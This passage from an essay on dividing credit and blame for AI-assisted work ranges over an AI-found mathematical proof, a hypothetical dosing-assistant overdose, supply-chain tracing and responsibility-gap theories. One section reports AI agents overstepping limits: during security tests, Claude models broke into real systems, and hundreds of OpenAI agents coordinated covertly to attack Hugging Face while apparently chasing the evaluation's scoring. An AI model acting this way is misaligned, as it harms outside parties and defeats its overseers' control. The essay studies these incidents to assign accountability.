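An earlier case offers a rough test of how much the guidance mattered. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a smaller result in number theory, which began when a non-mathematician asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. This person mostly sent encouragement, while Claude chose the mathematics, offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked out what the result meant and how it related to earlier work. Three months later, the same request produced a full proof with Alpöge in charge. The comparison is imperfect because the models and the known mathematics had both advanced, but it supports Marcus's view that the expert made a large difference.

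More people contributed after the announcement. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a complete check that found no errors. Within two days, Rubinstein had also written a 265-page draft guide to the argument with help from three companies' models. The draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but takes their proofs from the Lean version, so it is not yet a full explanation.

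If insight is much of what mathematicians want from a proof, the people who later supply it deserve more credit than they would get for tidying up someone else's discovery. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", although Lean has confirmed that it is. McBurnett also quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao asked mathematicians to care less about who proves something first, and more about explaining it, refereeing it and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, arguing that a proof should give people insight. "Empty" seems unfair to a proof that answered a question mathematicians had asked since 1859.

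### Rules for sharing the credit

Dividing credit by causal contribution is the most generous rule, because everyone who made a difference gets some. It would give credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, mathlib's contributors, the people who built the models and the people who prompted them. It would also give credit to whoever started the rumour that OpenAI heard on 1 September, although nobody would say that person helped to prove anything about fluids. Credit usually requires making a difference, but the difference also has to come from something worth admiring. The rule also needs a way to weigh contributions against each other, and attempts to quantify the weights have their own problems.

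Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a much stricter rule. An evaluator judging a paper as human research should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains might include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept, organising a theory or taking responsibility for the mathematics. Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries passengers a long way but doesn't choose their destination.

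Guo's rule removes the reward for hiding AI use by applying the same standard to every paper. This is useful in practice because nobody can reliably tell from a paper's style whether its author used AI. Guo still wants authors to disclose what the tools did, and counts a clear account of failed attempts slightly in a paper's favour.

But Guo's rule rewards scarcity, whereas Porsdam Mann and colleagues' account of credit allows for effort. Under Guo's rule, a student who spends a year proving a lemma by hand gets no credit if a standard tool can prove it in a minute. This may be sensible when a journal is deciding what to publish, but harsh when a university is deciding whether the student has learned to do research. The standard also rises with every new model, so a fair evaluator would have to judge the work against the tools that existed when the author did it. Otherwise, a good paper would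 lose its merit a few months after publication.

OpenAI's proof shows a gap in the rule. The company used an internal model that outsiders could not use, so a standard tool might well have failed to reproduce the proof. Subtracting only what standard tools can do would then credit OpenAI's staff with much of the model's work. An evaluator would also need to subtract what the AI actually did, which requires a record of its work. The prompts and reasoning summaries that AGMAI wants laboratories to publish would provide much of that record.

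Giovanni Mongardi would deny the prompter authorship altogether. In a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on a social network for mathematicians, Mongardi says that everybody condemns a person who buys a finished paper, learns its content and perhaps rewrites it, but some people accept a person who types a known question into a language model, comes to understand the answer and writes it down. He argues that nobody could tell these two people apart, so nobody can claim authorship of a result in a world where AI proves results.

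The comparison fits the person who sent Claude encouragement in August, since presenting that result as one's own discovery would be much like buying it. But it doesn't fit Alpöge well, who had chosen the ideas to combine and the setting in which to combine them. The finished proofs might not show this difference, but a record of the sessions could, so Mongardi's argument supports demanding records more than abolishing authorship. Buying a paper is wrong largely because the buyer deceives people about who wrote it. Someone who says openly that a model found the proof deceives nobody, and can still earn credit for explaining it well.

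None of these rules divides credit sensibly for everybody, but together they suggest a way to do it. Prompters should get credit for the choices and guidance that a record shows they supplied, which would give Alpöge a great deal and the August prompter very little. The announcement, as well as the references, should name earlier mathematicians whose strategy a proof follows. A laboratory that pays for the computing is much like a research funder, and under medical journals' rules funding alone doesn't make anyone an author. Laboratory staff who also direct the agents deserve credit for that under their own names.

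The people who build a model deserve credit for a tool that can do such things, much as a telescope maker does, but they don't make a new discovery each time someone uses it. Whether the model itself deserves credit is harder to decide. The √*X* suggestion looks a lot like talent, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues say can earn credit. But praise for Claude is also advertising for Anthropic, and Guo advises reading such companies' announcements partly as business communication. A plain description of what the model did gives readers what they need without settling whether software can deserve praise.

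In the twin discovery, the doctor who asked the dosing assistant to look for patterns would get modest credit for asking the question and recognising that the answer mattered. The people who ran the trial would get more, because no assistant could have treated the patients for them. The fine-tuner would get some credit for adapting the model, though not for the test it skipped.

### How blame reaches the nearest person

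In the wrong-dose case, the fine-tuner saved itself some work by skipping the test, and that carelessness is enough for blame. The hospital is also to blame because it stopped having a pharmacist check each dose. The credit–blame asymmetry is usually an argument about users, but it applies just as well to organisations, whose worst failures may be omissions.

People often blame only the user, however. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complicated automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. The liability sink in the Uber case is similar, but that term is about legal consequences,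 while a person who becomes a moral crumple zone can also lose their reputation or the trust of colleagues.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots reacted wrongly and the aircraft stalled. But they had to take over suddenly, with confusing information, after automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, so pilot error explains only part of the accident.

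An experiment on car crashes suggests that the public tends to judge this way. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that people blamed a human driver more than an automated system when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. Robin's story could not show such a tendency, because participants had nobody else to blame.

The doctor who accepted the wrong dose could easily become a moral crumple zone. The doctor's name is on the prescription, and the patient has probably never heard of the fine-tuner. The hospital can truthfully say that the assistant only made a recommendation and that a qualified person approved it. But the hospital had removed the pharmacist, so the doctor's glance at the screen had to serve in place of two checks.

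The doctor may still be at fault. If the doctor prescribed the drug every week, a dose more than twice the usual size should have stood out, and approving it was careless. If the drug was unfamiliar and the hospital had told staff that the assistant was reliable, the mistake is much easier to excuse. In either case, using AI doesn't lower the standard the doctor has to meet. The credit–blame asymmetry implies only this about users, not that the doctor should take all the blame.

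Blaming the hospital more need not mean blaming the doctor less. The doctor can be fully to blame for approving an obviously strange dose, and the fine-tuner fully to blame for skipping the test that would have caught it. Compensation does have to be divided, because the patient's losses come to a certain sum. The scale in Robin's story, which ran up to "all of it", can make blame look like a fixed amount too.

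A hospital's publicity can show whether it is dividing responsibility unfairly. If it announces detecting the drug interaction as an achievement of its AI programme but describes the wrong dose as one doctor's error, it takes credit for choosing and running the assistant while denying any part in a harm that came from the same decisions. Disciplining the doctor would also leave the fine-tuned model unchanged, so the next patient who needed the drug could get the same overdose.

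## Tracing a harm back through the chain

To prevent another overdose, someone has to work backwards from the patient to find out why the assistant recommended the wrong dose. OPERA's members could trace a false result to one badly fitted fibre because they had access to the clock, the timing tests and several years of data. With an AI product, the evidence is usually split among several firms, some of which don't know about each other.

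*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model for this work. It examines whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. The researchers decided which organisations were involved in each of 9,001 incidents from three public databases, then compared 1,901 of these incidents with the companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Two language models did the coding from written rules, and the researchers checked samples against a human coder. The rules serve a statistical study, but most of them also suit an investigation of a single harm.

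### Working backwards

An investigator can take five steps:

1. Fix the harmful event: what happened, to whom, and when it began.
2. List who held each position in the chain.
3. Find the component that failed.
4. Establish what each party had changed.
5. Mark what nobody could find out.

Where investigators set the start and end of an event determines what else they need to examine. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a continuous episode as one incident and, where they can, date it from the start of the harm rather than from the first report. In the wrong-dose case, that means searching for earlier patients who received the same drug. If several doctors accepted doses 2.2 times too high, one doctor's carelessness no longer explains much.

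The coders looked for a deployer, a provider that put the system on the market or into service under its own name, and an upstream provider that supplied the part that failed. They marked each position as named, described (such as "a US regional bank") or unknown. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. When hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant in April 2026, one public database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues count only Meta, which built and ran the assistant, as a deployer.

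These three positions fit the dosing assistant only partly. The hospital is the deployer, and the fine-tuner is the provider if it sold the assistant under its own name. The data provider counts as the upstream provider because its records were the part that failed. The positions leave out the model developer and also the doctor, who acted under the hospital's authority. An investigator should still list all five parties, since nobody knows at the start whose component failed.

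The coders had to identify the failed part before looking up who supplied it. One of their rules is that "the product in the headline is not automatically the component". News reports about the overdose would probably name the hospital or the well-known company that made the underlying model, but neither supplied the faulty records.

Allmendinger and colleagues didn't need to establish what each party had changed, but an investigator does. The investigator does this by comparing what each party received with what it passed on. In this case, the data provider sold the clinic's records unchanged, the fine-tuner turned them into a model, and the hospital changed its procedures. The comparison should include checks that somebody skipped or removed, because a missing check leaves no faulty part to examine.

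The coders also had to support every label with exact words from a record or article. If they found none, they wrote "unknown" rather than guess from general knowledge. Investigators should follow the same rule, because they may be tempted to assume that an unnamed model came from the biggest developer. They should also note whether the missing information no longer exists or a firm is withholding it, because a court or regulator may be able to make the firm share it.

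### How often anyone can name the parties

Allmendinger and colleagues do not report how often their coders could identify each position. The nearest figure is for malicious use, where the records for 1,706 of 3,828 incidents (about 45%) named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents. That figure is rough because, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, people submit the underlying reports voluntarily and the classification had not yet been systematically validated.

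Deployers seem harder to identify than providers. The two language models read the same articles, and their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings, although filings are for investors and a company might tell an investigator more.

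Sometimes only one link in the chain is unknown. In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon was plainly the deployer, but the reports do not name the machine's maker. In other cases, almost every link is unknown. According to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent calling itself "MJ Rathbun" researched Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, and published a blog post criticizing him in February 2026 after a dispute over a proposed code change. The report identifies neither the agent's operator nor its underlying model.

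Better technical identification would not completely solve this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

### Why the trail runs out

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a party cannot see. For most firms, it is one or two steps away. The hospital bought from the fine-tuner, which bought from the data provider, which got its records from the clinic. The original mistake is therefore three steps from the hospital, probably just beyond its horizon.

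The horizon also affects what records people keep. Cobbe and colleagues note that parties who don't know whom they may have to answer to don't know what information to retain, or in what form. The clinic had no reason to save notes on how its staff entered patients' weights in case a stranger's software miscalculated a dose years later.

Even good records may not last long enough for an investigator to use them. In cases where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when a harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were 485 days or more. A firm that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost the earliest ones before the listing date in more than half of these cases. Providers also update their models, and the route that data takes between services can vary between requests, so an investigator who repeats the doctor's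 question months later may be testing a different chain.

Asking each firm to explain its part is a weak substitute for seeing the records. Hopkins and colleagues show, with theory and experiments, that explanations become less faithful as a supply chain gets longer and wider. They also describe loops, in which a model's output becomes training data for a later version. If the next dosing assistant were trained on the hospital's records of wrong doses, those records would look like independent evidence that the high doses were normal.

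A search for the faulty component can also fail because no component is faulty by itself. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems that combine a program for reading CVs, a ranking algorithm and a cut-off score, often from different suppliers. Each may seem unbiased in isolation but contribute to discrimination when the employer puts them together.

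Suppose two groups of 100 applicants are equally qualified, but a CV reader misreads some of one group's qualifications and lowers each member's score by three points out of 100. With a cut-off of 50, 80 people from the unaffected group pass and 76 from the affected group, a ratio of 95%. With a cut-off of 70, where more applicants score close to the cut-off, 40 pass from the unaffected group and 28 from the affected group, a ratio of 70%. That is below the four-fifths ratio that US guidelines use as a warning sign of discrimination. The supplier of the CV reader can fairly describe a three-point error as small, and the employer can fairly call 70 an ordinary cut-off. The investigator has to test both cut-offs with and without the error to see that the large gap appears only when the error is combined with the higher cut-off.

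Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that no single party can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. This seems too pessimistic, because they also propose audits of complete systems, which would work if the parties gave one auditor access to every part. Getting that access is the harder problem. Under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, suppliers can cite trade secrets to decline to take part in an audit.

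### What the maps add

Public maps of the AI industry might help investigators trace a harm a little further along the supply chain. Cen and colleagues mapped 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links between them, after removing organisations that rarely appeared in their documents. Some of the links reveal indirect connections that a customer might miss. For example, ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Scale AI prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so an investigator who found the same labelling error in these companies' products would have an obvious reason to check Scale AI's work.

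The links on the map are mostly reliable. The researchers checked a random 50 of the extracted relationships against their sources and found 45 correct in every respect and one with the wrong status. They could not check the other four. But about 80% of the links rest on a single document, and the search started from 36 large model developers, so it would be unlikely to find a small company that fine-tunes dosing software. Since the map connects organisations and not particular versions of their products, an investigator could use it to decide whom to ask, but not to establish what went into the assistant.

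### What technical methods can recover

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if certain examples had been missing from its training. The most direct method is to leave them out, train the model again and compare the outputs. If the fine-tuner bought records from 20 suppliers and each training run cost $500, leaving out one supplier at a time would cost $10,000, which is affordable after a serious injury. A developer that spent tens of millions of dollars on training could not retrain its model once for each data supplier.

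Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the effect without retraining. They often calculate how a little more training on one example would have shifted the model, and whether that shift would have made the output more likely. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that for large models, these estimates often correlate only weakly with the actual effect of removing the data. Their own method is far more accurate, but it has to work back through the whole training run for each output it explains.

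A high score also doesn't mean that a record contains the mistake. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched more than 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for the examples that influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method was the best at finding influential examples, but a traditional text search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. An investigator would want to use both, but each requires the training data, which the hospital doesn't have.

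When several AI agents work on a task, investigators can search the log for the step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define that step as the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, had people mark the responsible agent and step, and asked language models to find them. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the best score for the exact step was 14.2%. Judging the log one step at a time located errors better than reading it all at once, but it took several times as much computation because the model repeatedly reread earlier steps.

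The main tests used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so today's models would probably do better. But even an accurate method would find only errors that appear in the log. It could not find the pharmacist's missing check or a warning that another firm never passed on.

### Two incidents from 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

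Both the open connection and the model's recklessness contributed to the harm. Without the connection, the same behaviour would have stayed inside the test. Even with it, a more cautious model would have noticed the evidence and stopped. If an investigator looked no further than the misconfiguration, the network would be fixed but the recklessness would go unaddressed until the next test revealed it. Network settings show how the models could reach the internet, and transcripts show how they interpreted the signs that they had. The trace should also include the false assurance that everything was simulated, because it made the reckless choice more likely.

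In OpenAI's case, the number of agents made the harm difficult to trace. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

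It is more useful here to look for causes the 700 agents shared than for one agent that failed, because the attack would probably have gone ahead with 699. Possible shared causes include the failure to isolate the agents and the way OpenAI set up the evaluation. METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. About 500 other agents used the board without joining the attack, so access to it cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing their logs with those of the 700 might show what else mattered.

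OpenAI had developed the models and was running the test. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' rules, a company that tests its own unreleased model also counts as the deployer, so OpenAI occupies every position in the chain. This removes much of the problem that Cobbe and colleagues describe, because no outside supplier can withhold records and OpenAI cannot attribute the agents' behaviour to a customer's changes. The investigator still has to find out which teams chose the model, designed the test and monitored it, but the same management can order all of them to answer.

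Almost all the evidence belongs to the company under investigation. Hugging Face could examine the intrusion on its own computers but not the agents' reasoning. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents from 18 publishers about the incident, but reporters without access to the logs can't establish what happened inside the test. Outsiders need either the company's cooperation, as METR did, or legal power to demand documents.

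California may obtain that power through the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. Logs of the agents' actions cannot establish what the company knew, so emails, risk assessments and records of earlier incidents would be more relevant to these allegations.

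### Tracing the wrong dose

The hospital can start with the prescription and the assistant's saved answer, which show that the doctor accepted a dose 2.2 times the one in a standard dosing table. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so if other patients' doses of this drug are too high by the same factor and doses of other drugs are correct, a unit mix-up is the leading explanation. But the hospital's own records can't show who made the mistake.

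| Evidence | Who holds it | What it exposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription and saved answer | Hospital | The doctor accepted the assistant's dose | Why the dose was too high |
| Staff procedures and their dates | Hospital | Pharmacists had stopped checking each dose | Whether a pharmacist would have noticed |
| The same question put to the general model | Developer or fine-tuner | Whether the error came in with the medical version | Whether data or training method caused it |
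| Retraining with corrected weights | Fine-tuner | The mislabelled units caused the error | Who mislabelled them |
| Test records | Fine-tuner | Nobody compared the doses with a standard table | Why the fine-tuner skipped the test |
| Records as sold and as received | Data provider | The provider passed on the clinic's column unchanged | Whether anyone there noticed |
| Original patient charts | Clinic | Staff entered kilograms under "pounds" | Who did it, if nobody logged the entries |

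Correcting the weights in the records is a better experiment than deleting them. If the retrained assistant recommends about 5 milligrams per kilogram, the units were the cause. An assistant trained without the records might give a wrong dose because it had never learned about the drug, and the investigator could mistake that for evidence that the records were harmless.

The general model is worth testing early, if the version the fine-tuner used is still available, because the test takes minutes and could clear the developer. If the model gives the right dose, the investigator can concentrate on the fine-tuner and its data. If it gives the same wrong dose, the error may predate the fine-tuning, and the developer would have to search its own training data.

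Retraining might show that the clinic's mistake caused the overdose, but it would not reveal the two missing checks. The investigator can find evidence of those only in the fine-tuner's test records and the hospital's procedures. If the fine-tuner has no test records, the investigator can only record "unknown", because the fine-tuner may have skipped the test or thrown away the results.

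## Weighing what each party knew and could control

Investigators may discover that the fine-tuner skipped a test and that the hospital stopped using a pharmacist, but they still have to judge how much each is to blame. That depends on what each knew at the time and could have done differently. Philosophers have given two reasons to fear that nobody will be responsible: too many people contributed, or none of them was in control.

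### Too many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to say who is responsible for its effects. He still argued for judging officials individually, by asking whether their actions made a difference and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. It was the first of four barriers to accountability she described, Singhal (2026) recounts in *The Conscience Fallacy*, and another was the habit of blaming the computer. Singhal argues that training makes the problem worse, because different people produce a model's data, rank its answers, and write its guiding principles, and their judgments end up mixed together in the model. In most institutions a second person has a chance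 to catch the first person's mistake, but a flaw in a model's training can reach everyone who uses the model at once.

Singhal also objects to saying that a model has "gone rogue", because the phrase shifts blame that belongs to people onto the model. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. A hospital would shift blame this way if it called the overdose an "AI error". Singhal would hold people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, which is close to Thompson's answer. This approach works only if somebody could have known or done something that would have made a difference.

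### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody could. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. People who burn down their own house with a candle are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks machines that learn upset this arrangement:

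1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they do.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the things these machines do.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns how people move around an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this failure. The system learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make some errors.

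Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the argument to AI agents. A user might give an agent a lawful goal, and the agent might commit a crime to achieve it, perhaps by hiring people online who don't know what their task is for. Neither the developer nor the user could have predicted this, so it seems that neither is responsible. Krook wants to change the criminal law to avoid that outcome. But people can be unable to predict a particular act and still be able to foresee that kind of act. Someone who lets a savage dog run loose can't predict whom it will bite, but can foresee that it might bite someone.

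In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap and treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technologies. His argument is convincing about answerability, because the lift company can explain how its system learns and correct it even if nobody was at fault for the failure. It is less convincing about blame, because a patient who has received a full explanation may still want to know who was at fault, and possibly nobody was.

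Another reply is that choosing to use something unpredictable can itself be a fault. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it seems to be the main one. A hospital that can't predict an assistant's doses knows this and can have someone check them.

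We might hold people responsible for an AI system because they chose it, as they might choose a tool or appoint an agent, but Reed and colleagues limit that responsibility. The law does not hold people responsible for every failure of a tool or an agent. Their responsibility depends on which failures they could foresee and what precautions they took. This seems right morally as well, because using an unpredictable machine can be acceptable, but not without suitable precautions.

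Matthias's medical example is harder. A system diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Having an expert check every diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose. If a healthy patient gets a false alarm after everyone has taken reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, so this kind of gap in responsibility is not new, although AI may make it bigger.

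Several people are at fault for the wrong dose, so this case has no responsibility gap. The assistant did not keep learning in the hospital, and the fine-tuner skipped a simple test that would have exposed the defect. The difficulty is comparing how much each person is at fault.

Matthias has since described a more practical problem. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". In that case, nobody can hold the responsible party to account.

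### Hilbert's five layers

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, PNAS, October 2026) starts from the human choices behind a system instead of its unpredictability. Before any system can learn, somebody must choose its objective function, the formula that scores its performance during training. Other people make further choices at every later stage. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits about social media and AI, sorts these choices into five layers. The last column of the table applies these layers to the dosing assistant.

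| Layer | Who decides | What they decide | Dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors, developer | What the system should optimise for | It should match past prescriptions |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | Data, design, and feedback on answers | It learns from the faulty records |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Audience, instructions, safeguards and warnings | The hospital drops the pharmacist's check |
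| 3. User interaction | User | What to ask for | The doctor requests a dose |
| 4. Duty of care | Users, operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Staff could notice unusually high doses |

An American health algorithm shows why Hilbert begins with the objective. Its designers meant no harm and wanted to find patients who needed extra care, but they chose to have it predict healthcare costs instead of health needs. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help.

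Hilbert grades responsibility by how specific each party's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. The scale comes from criminal law and runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. Someone who asks an assistant for a lethal dose in order to kill a patient is at the top of the scale. A developer that trained a general model had no particular dose in mind, so it is responsible only for risks it knew or should have known about.

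Hilbert then asks three questions at each layer:

- **Attribution:** Was this the party's own choice, and how specific was its intention?
- **Causation:** Did the choice help to cause the harm, was that kind of harm foreseeable, and would a reasonable alternative have reduced the risk? For users, did their instructions dominate the result, and did they get round reasonable safeguards?
- **Apportionment:** What share of the responsibility follows from these answers?

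The hospital's part is fairly easy to judge this way. It chose to drop the pharmacist's check, which exists to catch dosing errors, and a pharmacist would probably have noticed a dose 2.2 times too high. The hospital clearly bears some responsibility, but we can't determine from this whether its share is 20% or 60%.

### A die with many sides

Hilbert explains the grading with a die. The manufacturer of a die that always lands on the same number knows the result in advance, while the manufacturer of a fair die chooses only the odds. Suppose rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for five sixes (1 in 7,776), but the chance for five of any number is about 0.08% (1 in 1,296). If 10,000 people each roll five times, about eight of them will suffer the damage. The manufacturer can't know who they will be, but can be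 almost certain that there will be some.

A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer has shaped the odds. This is a good answer to Matthias, because a manufacturer that sells thousands of dice can't excuse the harm by saying that each roll was unpredictable. Hilbert's real example uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, but OpenAI can't claim it didn't expect to have such users.

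The maker of a die can calculate the odds from its shape, but a fine-tuner has to estimate a model's odds of error by testing it. The company that skipped the dosing test sold its model without estimating how often it would get doses wrong.

Hilbert's view of warnings is less convincing. Hilbert suggests that if the manufacturer clearly warns people about five in a row, that might be enough to shift responsibility to the user. This is reasonable if the user can stop after four. But a doctor who sees "doses may be wrong" on every screen can't tell which dose is wrong, and the patient never sees the warning. A warning should shift responsibility only if it gives somebody a realistic way to avoid the harm.

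### What an unbroken chain proves

According to Hilbert, the chain of human choices is "never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". It would break only if a system could replace all the goals that people gave it, and no existing system can. Even if this is true, it shows only that people helped to cause the result, as they did with the twin discovery and with every injury from a kitchen knife.

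*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes a factory that makes cars by itself once a worker presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute that changes the design. The worker started the process, but Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold them fully responsible for a change they could neither foresee nor control. If the car crashes, the engineers who let the robots improvise are more answerable than the worker.

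Responsibility in Hilbert's framework therefore depends mainly on foreseeability and reasonable alternatives. These are the ordinary tests for negligence, and they would apply even if nobody had traced any intentions. This matters for the wrong dose, because its causes were largely mistakes and omissions. Nobody intended to record kilograms under "pounds", and the fine-tuner may have forgotten the test. Somebody did intend to train on those records and release the model, as Hilbert could reply, but that would be just as true if the records had been perfect.

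The framework is more useful when somebody made a deliberate choice that is easy to overlook. Hilbert cites the July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody told the agents to do that, but the operator had switched off safety controls and given them only the goal of scoring well. Both decisions made reckless behaviour more likely, and saying only that the agents "went rogue" would leave those decisions out.

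Weighing what each party knew and could control does not determine each one's share of responsibility. If we call the fine-tuner reckless and the hospital negligent, we still don't know whether to divide responsibility 60–40 or 80–20. Hilbert says a rule has to set the shares because nobody can determine them as precise probabilities, and admits that each company's proportional contribution is hard to prove. Formal measures are meant to supply these numbers, but they have difficulties of their own.

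Even the ranking of who is most responsible is uncertain, because someone has to decide whether specific intention or causation matters more. The doctor had the most specific intention in the chain, having asked for a dose of one drug for one patient. Ranking people by specificity would put the doctor first and create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Judging by causation would make the doctor less responsible, because the doctor made an ordinary request and evaded no safeguards.

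### How much the fine-tuner changes

Hilbert's table has no row for a fine-tuner, although a separate fine-tuning company appears later in the article. The fine-tuner of the dosing assistant set a new objective, chose new data and decided to sell the result to hospitals, so its choices belong to the first three layers.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that liability rules treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration", because it changes what the model can do, what risks it carries and where it is suitable. The proposal has five elements, which would affect the dosing fine-tuner roughly as follows:

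| Element of Zhang's proposal | What it could mean for the dosing fine-tuner |
|---|---|
| Responsibility follows the ability to control | It answers for the medical training, which it ran |
| The duty of care lasts throughout fine-tuning | It must choose data, train, test and monitor with care |
| Data has its own liability rules | Using mislabelled records counts as a failure in itself |
| An objective standard decides what was foreseeable | Not having thought about units is no excuse if a competent firm would have |
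| Fine-tuners must disclose risks and keep records | It must tell hospitals that it skipped the test |

The duty to keep records would be especially useful because a fine-tuner that throws away its test results may otherwise be better off than one that keeps them.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat every output as the joint product of the developer and whoever customised the model. The customiser's influence grows with the extent of the changes. Writing a careful prompt is near the bottom of their scale, giving the model a company's documents to consult is higher, and fine-tuning is higher still. They recommend keeping the original model for the kind of test that could clear the developer of blame for the wrong dose. If the original behaves well, they think it reasonable to blame the customisation.

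In other cases, this test can clear a developer too easily. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains that training a model on harmless specialist data can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and that adding even a few harmful examples can strengthen this effect. The original model would pass its tests even though its safeguards were too fragile to survive ordinary customisation. Comparing the two versions shows when a fault appeared, but not who should have prevented it. The amount of customisation is also only a rough guide to its effect, since one mislabelled column was enough to more than double a dose.

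In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) considers a similar case. A developer gives a university a copy of its newest model, the university carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that the developer should be liable unless it had reason to expect carelessness. People can modify a general model in so many ways that its developer can't foresee or insure against every mistake. But Ramakrishnan calls it "indefensible" to say that developers should never be liable for enabling harmful changes.

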